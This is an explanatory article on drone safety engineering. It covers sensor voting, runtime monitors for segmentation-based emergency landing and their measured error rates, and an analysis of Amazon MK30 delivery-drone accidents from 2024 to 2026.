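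The height of a drone's fall often matters more than its flying speed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the maximum weight of the MK30, Amazon's delivery drone, as 82 pounds (37 kg). An MK30 of that weight falling 66 metres would hit the ground with about 24,000 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. That is more than 80 times the 290 joules that EASA's crash model treats as survivable. To stay under that limit in a fall from that height, a drone would have to weigh less than half a kilogram. A parachute can slow a heavier drone, but it needs enough height to open, and both drift with the wind.

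### Restricted areas

If people cannot get near the machine, their safety does not depend on the detector. This assumes that the boundary holds, and that assumption was the weak point of the low ratings in the parcel depot. A drone's boundary usually exists only in software, so it also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If that estimate can be wrong by 10 metres and the drone needs 3 seconds to turn back at 20 metres per second, the software has to react 70 metres before the real boundary.

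Restrictions also limit what the machine can do. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, argue that a drone crossing a city is unlikely to stay over sparsely populated ground for its whole route, because it will encounter busy roads and crowds.

### Simple sensors and voting

A laser scanner that measures distance can stop a robot without recognising what is in front of it. This protects people in any clothing or posture, provided they are in the beam's path and reflect it. A scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects the legs of a table but not the tabletop, which may be level with the robot's upper half. Scanners can also miss thin objects. Narrow beams sent out 0.25 degrees apart are 4.4 cm apart at a distance of 10 metres, so a cable 1 cm thick can hang between them.

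Engineers can also combine several sensors and let them vote. Suppose a drone has three sensors that report whether it has landed. Each wrongly reports a landing on one flight in 1,000 and fails to report a real landing once in 100. If their errors are independent, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Sensors that must agree before the motors stop | Motors stop in the air | Motors keep running after landing |
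|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 in 100 |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a sensible compromise here, because spinning rotors on the ground can injure someone too. A robot should normally stop if any one sensor indicates a person, although its operator must then accept more needless stops.

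Voting fails when errors are not independent. If rain affects two of the three sensors in the same way, their wrong readings outvote the correct one. Voting is also harder to apply to learned perception than to a yes-or-no signal. Before three detectors can vote on whether a person is present, software has to match the bounding boxes that refer to the same person, and it can match them incorrectly.

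### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a component while the machine is operating and can override it. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes several kinds of monitor for trained models. Some check whether the input resembles the training data, others look for unusual activity inside the network, and others examine the network's output, for example by treating low scores as a warning. All of them depend on an error leaving some sign that the monitor can detect in time.

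They also depend on the machine having something safer to do. Suppose a perception system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. Its monitor catches nine of the errors but rejects 5% of the correct decisions, or about 500. The machine therefore switches to its fallback manoeuvre about 509 times to avoid nine errors. If the fallback causes an accident once in 50 uses, it causes about ten accidents, so the machine would have been safer without the monitor.

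A wheeled cart can simply stop, but walking robots and drones need a more elaborate fallback. In 2021, Guerin and colleagues proposed these responses for a city drone:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| An outside service is briefly unavailable | Hover |
| Communication is lost for good, or a fault leaves the drone able to navigate | Return to base |
| The drone can no longer navigate but can still control its path | Choose a landing spot and land there |
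| The drone can neither continue nor land safely | Stop the motors and open a parachute |

The last response needs no perception, but the drone comes down on whatever is below. Landing at a chosen spot avoids this but usually requires a camera and a trained model.

### Requirements for a camera-guided landing

The drone in the 2021 study was about 1 metre across, weighed 7 kg and flew at about 120 metres, carrying equipment such as defibrillators. Guerin and colleagues found that the drone would need SAIL V, the second-highest level, under the 2019 edition of SORA, the drone risk assessment. A parachute reduced the harm to a pedestrian from a possible death to a slight injury, but a drone that floats down onto a busy road can still cause a crash that kills several people.

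SORA gave no credit at that time for finding a safe landing spot during the flight. The current edition allows one point for observing the ground and avoiding people. Guerin and colleagues proposed their own requirements, following SORA's division between how well a measure works and how good the evidence is:

- The landing spot must not contain a high-risk area such as a busy road. It may contain people only if a proven measure, such as a parachute, protects them.
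- The method must work in the particular city and at the height, season and time of day of the flights.
- For more than the lowest credit, it must allow for wind, delays and single malfunctions.
- For medium confidence in the evidence, the developer must test the method on public images and on video from the area of operation. A runtime monitor must check every function that relies on machine learning or complex image processing.
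- For high confidence, an independent body must validate the results, and the tests must cover a wide range of light and weather.

The monitor is required because nobody can fully specify what a road looks like from the air. Requiring it is a good response to this problem, but it only helps if the monitor works.

### How the landing system works

The system uses a segmentation network, a trained model that assigns every pixel in an image to one of eight classes: building, road, parked car, moving car, tree, low vegetation, person or background. The software looks for an area free of roads and cars, and a monitor checks that area before the drone goes there.

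The 2021 monitor estimated how uncertain the network was. It ran the network ten times on the same part of the image, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off. If the score for "road" changed a lot between runs, the network was uncertain. The monitor accepted a pixel only if

μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The limit is one-eighth, the score that a random guess among eight classes would give. A pixel with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 comes to 0.11 and passes. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the result is 0.14 and the monitor rejects it. The pixel has to pass this test for roads, parked cars and moving cars.

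Checking an image of about a million pixels took just under 5 seconds, and checking a full image took more than a minute, so the monitor examined only the spots the network had already proposed.

The first results came from two example images. The network clearly failed on one, taken at sunset. The monitor warned about a large part of the road area that the network had missed, but it also overlooked many regions containing roads. Guerin and colleagues called for a quantitative study, which they published the following year.

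### Hazards caught and safe spots rejected

The 2022 version also ruled out buildings and kept a margin of at least 2 metres around each landing spot. Guerin and colleagues tested it with several monitors on 70 city images taken from about 50 metres up, and on copies with artificial disturbances such as fog and motion blur. The network's first pass used a reduced image to save time, so the simplest monitor ran the same network again on a full-resolution image of the proposed spot. The strictest monitor added the uncertainty estimate and a rule that rejected pixels that might belong to either a safe or an unsafe class.

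| Images | Monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Unsafe spots accepted | Safe spots rejected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Full resolution only | 82% | 18% | 11% | 2 s |
| Clear | Strictest | 91% | 9% | 21% | 36 s |
| Fog | Full resolution only | 66% | 34% | 20% | 0.5 s |
| Fog | Strictest | 81% | 19% | 33% | 30 s |
| Motion blur | Full resolution only | 94% | 6% | 51% | 0.6 s |
| Motion blur | Strictest | 97% | 3% | 54% | 24 s |

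The uncertainty estimate, the main idea of the 2021 monitor, contributed almost nothing. On clear images, adding it to the full-resolution check left the share of unsafe spots caught at 82% but raised the extra time from 2 to 35 seconds. The researchers suspect it didn't help because the network had too few layers in which units could be switched off.

The strictest monitor caught the most hazards but did not make the drone safest. Guerin and colleagues gave each landing spot a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for a spot that contained a road, car or building. In fog, the full-resolution check lowered the average score by 0.10, and the strictest monitor by only 0.07. A monitor that is too strict may reject every spot, and the drone then opens its parachute where it is.

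On average, every version still chose a better place than where the drone would have landed by opening its parachute immediately. On clear images, the network alone lowered the score by 0.50, and the full-resolution check lowered it by another 0.14. However, the camera pointed forwards at an angle, so the researchers had to use the bottom centre of each image as a stand-in for the ground below the drone.

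The published figures imply that about 36% of proposed spots were unsafe on clear images and 52% in fog. After the full-resolution check, about 10% of the accepted spots were still unsafe on clear images and 32% in fog. The chance of killing someone should be lower, because the drone goes to the best-ranked spot, which is probably safer than average, and even the corner of a parked car makes a spot count as unsafe. But the rates are far too high to support a safety argument, and Guerin and colleagues conclude that such monitors were not yet robust enough for critical systems.

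The figures date from 2022, and a newer network would probably make fewer mistakes, but the design would still have two weaknesses. The full-resolution check uses the same network as the first pass, so both may misclassify an unfamiliar surface. Also, none of the eight classes is for overhead wires. The software accepts "background" as a landing surface, ranked below grass, so no rule excludes a spot beneath a cable.

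### The Amazon MK30 accidents

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which takes off vertically and flies forwards on wings, has one such measure. When it meets an unexpected obstacle, bad weather or several system failures, it makes what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone switches to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear spot, so the fallback also depends on perception.

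| Date | Place | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon | Two drones collided during engine-failure tests |
| 16 December 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon | Two drones cut their motors in flight |
| 21 February 2025 | Pendleton, Oregon | A drone hit a cart while testing the fallback landing |
| 1 October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane |
| 18 November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone hit an internet cable |
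| 4 February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building |
| 20 November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a fibre-optic cable and came down on a roof |

All the Pendleton accidents happened at Amazon's test range. A competent hazard list would have included most of these events, which suggests that the weaknesses lay outside hazard identification.

### Motors cut in flight

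The two drones that cut their motors over Oregon in December 2024 had wrongly registered a landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause, which is an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The stated cause does not mention a learned component.

Sources disagree about whether rain contributed. Bloomberg, in an article republished by Claims Journal, cited NTSB documents in reporting that rain had interfered with the laser sensors. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, so the update's role is better established than the rain's.

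A false landing signal in flight and rain on a laser sensor are both obvious entries for a hazard list. The first is the textbook explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The weakness is more likely to lie in change control, the checks a team makes before it accepts a modification. When a height sensor is updated, someone should ask again what happens if it reports zero in flight. In Amazon's defence, the company was testing the new software at a closed site, so the tests exposed the error where it could do little harm. Drone News Africa quotes Amazon as saying that such tests are meant to push the drones past their limits.

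The design also had less protection than the previous model, whose two contact switches could together override the laser sensor. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. Kudrna said Amazon has found ways to replicate the removed switches and now uses several sensor inputs, so that one wrong laser reading cannot cause a crash. She also said the MK30 is safer and more reliable than its predecessor and meets the FAA's requirements.

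Nobody has repeated the flights with the switches fitted, so Kudrna is right that the outcome is uncertain. But Amazon's decision to replicate the switches suggests that the drone needed a second source of evidence. Kudrna declined to explain how the new system works, so outsiders cannot judge whether its inputs are independent.

Dust in a desert is as predictable as rain in Oregon, but Amazon discovered only after it began flying in the Arizona desert that dust could also disturb the height readings. It paused deliveries from January to April 2025.

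### A fallback landing that failed

In February 2025, Amazon tested the safe contingent landing by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above an MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

The team had put the cart there, so it was certainly on their list of hazards. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, and Amazon reported no mechanical fault. Of the published causes, this is the closest to a perception failure, but it leaves open whether the drone failed to detect the cart or detected it and descended anyway. The test also shows that a fallback can avoid one hazard by moving the drone towards another, which an analyst could miss by considering the two separately.

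### Two drones and one crane

Cranes are another obvious hazard, and Amazon already had ground crews scan for obstructions in the morning and again around midday. The crane in Tolleson went up after the morning scan, so the results of that scan were out of date. With two scans a day, an obstacle that appears just after the first can be missing from the map for about five hours.

A simpler rule, holding all departures when a drone stops transmitting, might have prevented the second collision. According to the NTSB's accounts, reproduced in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025), data from the first drone stopped at 09:49:03. The second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes later, at 09:56:25, and its data stopped near the crane at 09:58:08. The rule requires no knowledge of cranes, and a false alarm only delays some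 parcels.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots in the United States, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. Amazon resumed deliveries after a short pause and, according to Particle's *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, added visual inspections for moving obstructions. In its factual accounts, the NTSB does not attribute the crashes to a learned component.

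### Two cables, a year apart

In Waco, a drone was climbing away after delivering a parcel to a back garden when it clipped a thin overhead internet cable. The drone damaged its propellers but landed without injuring anyone. Air Freight News' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* quotes Amazon as saying the fallback landing worked as designed. The FAA opened an investigation, while the NTSB decided the event did not meet its threshold for one.

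The Michigan accident began the same way but ended worse. After making a delivery, the drone hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's roof and became entangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. Amazon reported no injuries. A fallback landing requires a drone that can still control its flight, and a collision may take away that control before the fallback begins.

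Overhead wires belong on any list of hazards for a drone that visits gardens. By November 2026, Amazon had also had a year to learn from the Waco accident, so failure to foresee the hazard is a poor explanation for the second accident. The weakness may lie in the drone's ability to detect thin cables, or in the evidence that it does so reliably. Successful deliveries are weak evidence, because a drone can fail to detect a cable and still happen to avoid it. Developers could learn more by hanging cables of different thicknesses over a test yard and counting how often the drone detects them in different light.

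After descending to drop a parcel, a drone could depend less on detection by climbing back along the same path until it is higher than the local poles, since that path was clear on the way down. This assumes accurate positioning, and it fails if a gust pushes the drone sideways.

No public finding attributes either cable strike to a learned component. As of late November 2026, the FAA was investigating the Michigan accident and the NTSB was gathering information. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *亚马逊送货无人机在美国密歇根州发生坠机事故，意外勾住光纤线路致坠落* (2026), identifies the aircraft as an MK30 and adds its own comment that the drone evidently failed to recognise the thin cable, which is a reasonable guess.

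Similar caution applies to the Richardson crash. The OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) lists it as an AI incident, but the entry's summary is AI-generated and does not establish a cause. The summary also mentions a small grass fire, whereas AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reports that the fire department found none. Amazon and the FAA were still investigating at the time.

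If investigators confirm that the Michigan drone failed to avoid a cable it should have detected, they will still need to find out why. The camera may not have resolved the cable, the perception software may have missed it in a clear image, or the planner may have routed the drone too close to a cable that was in the world model. A better detector would fix only the second fault.
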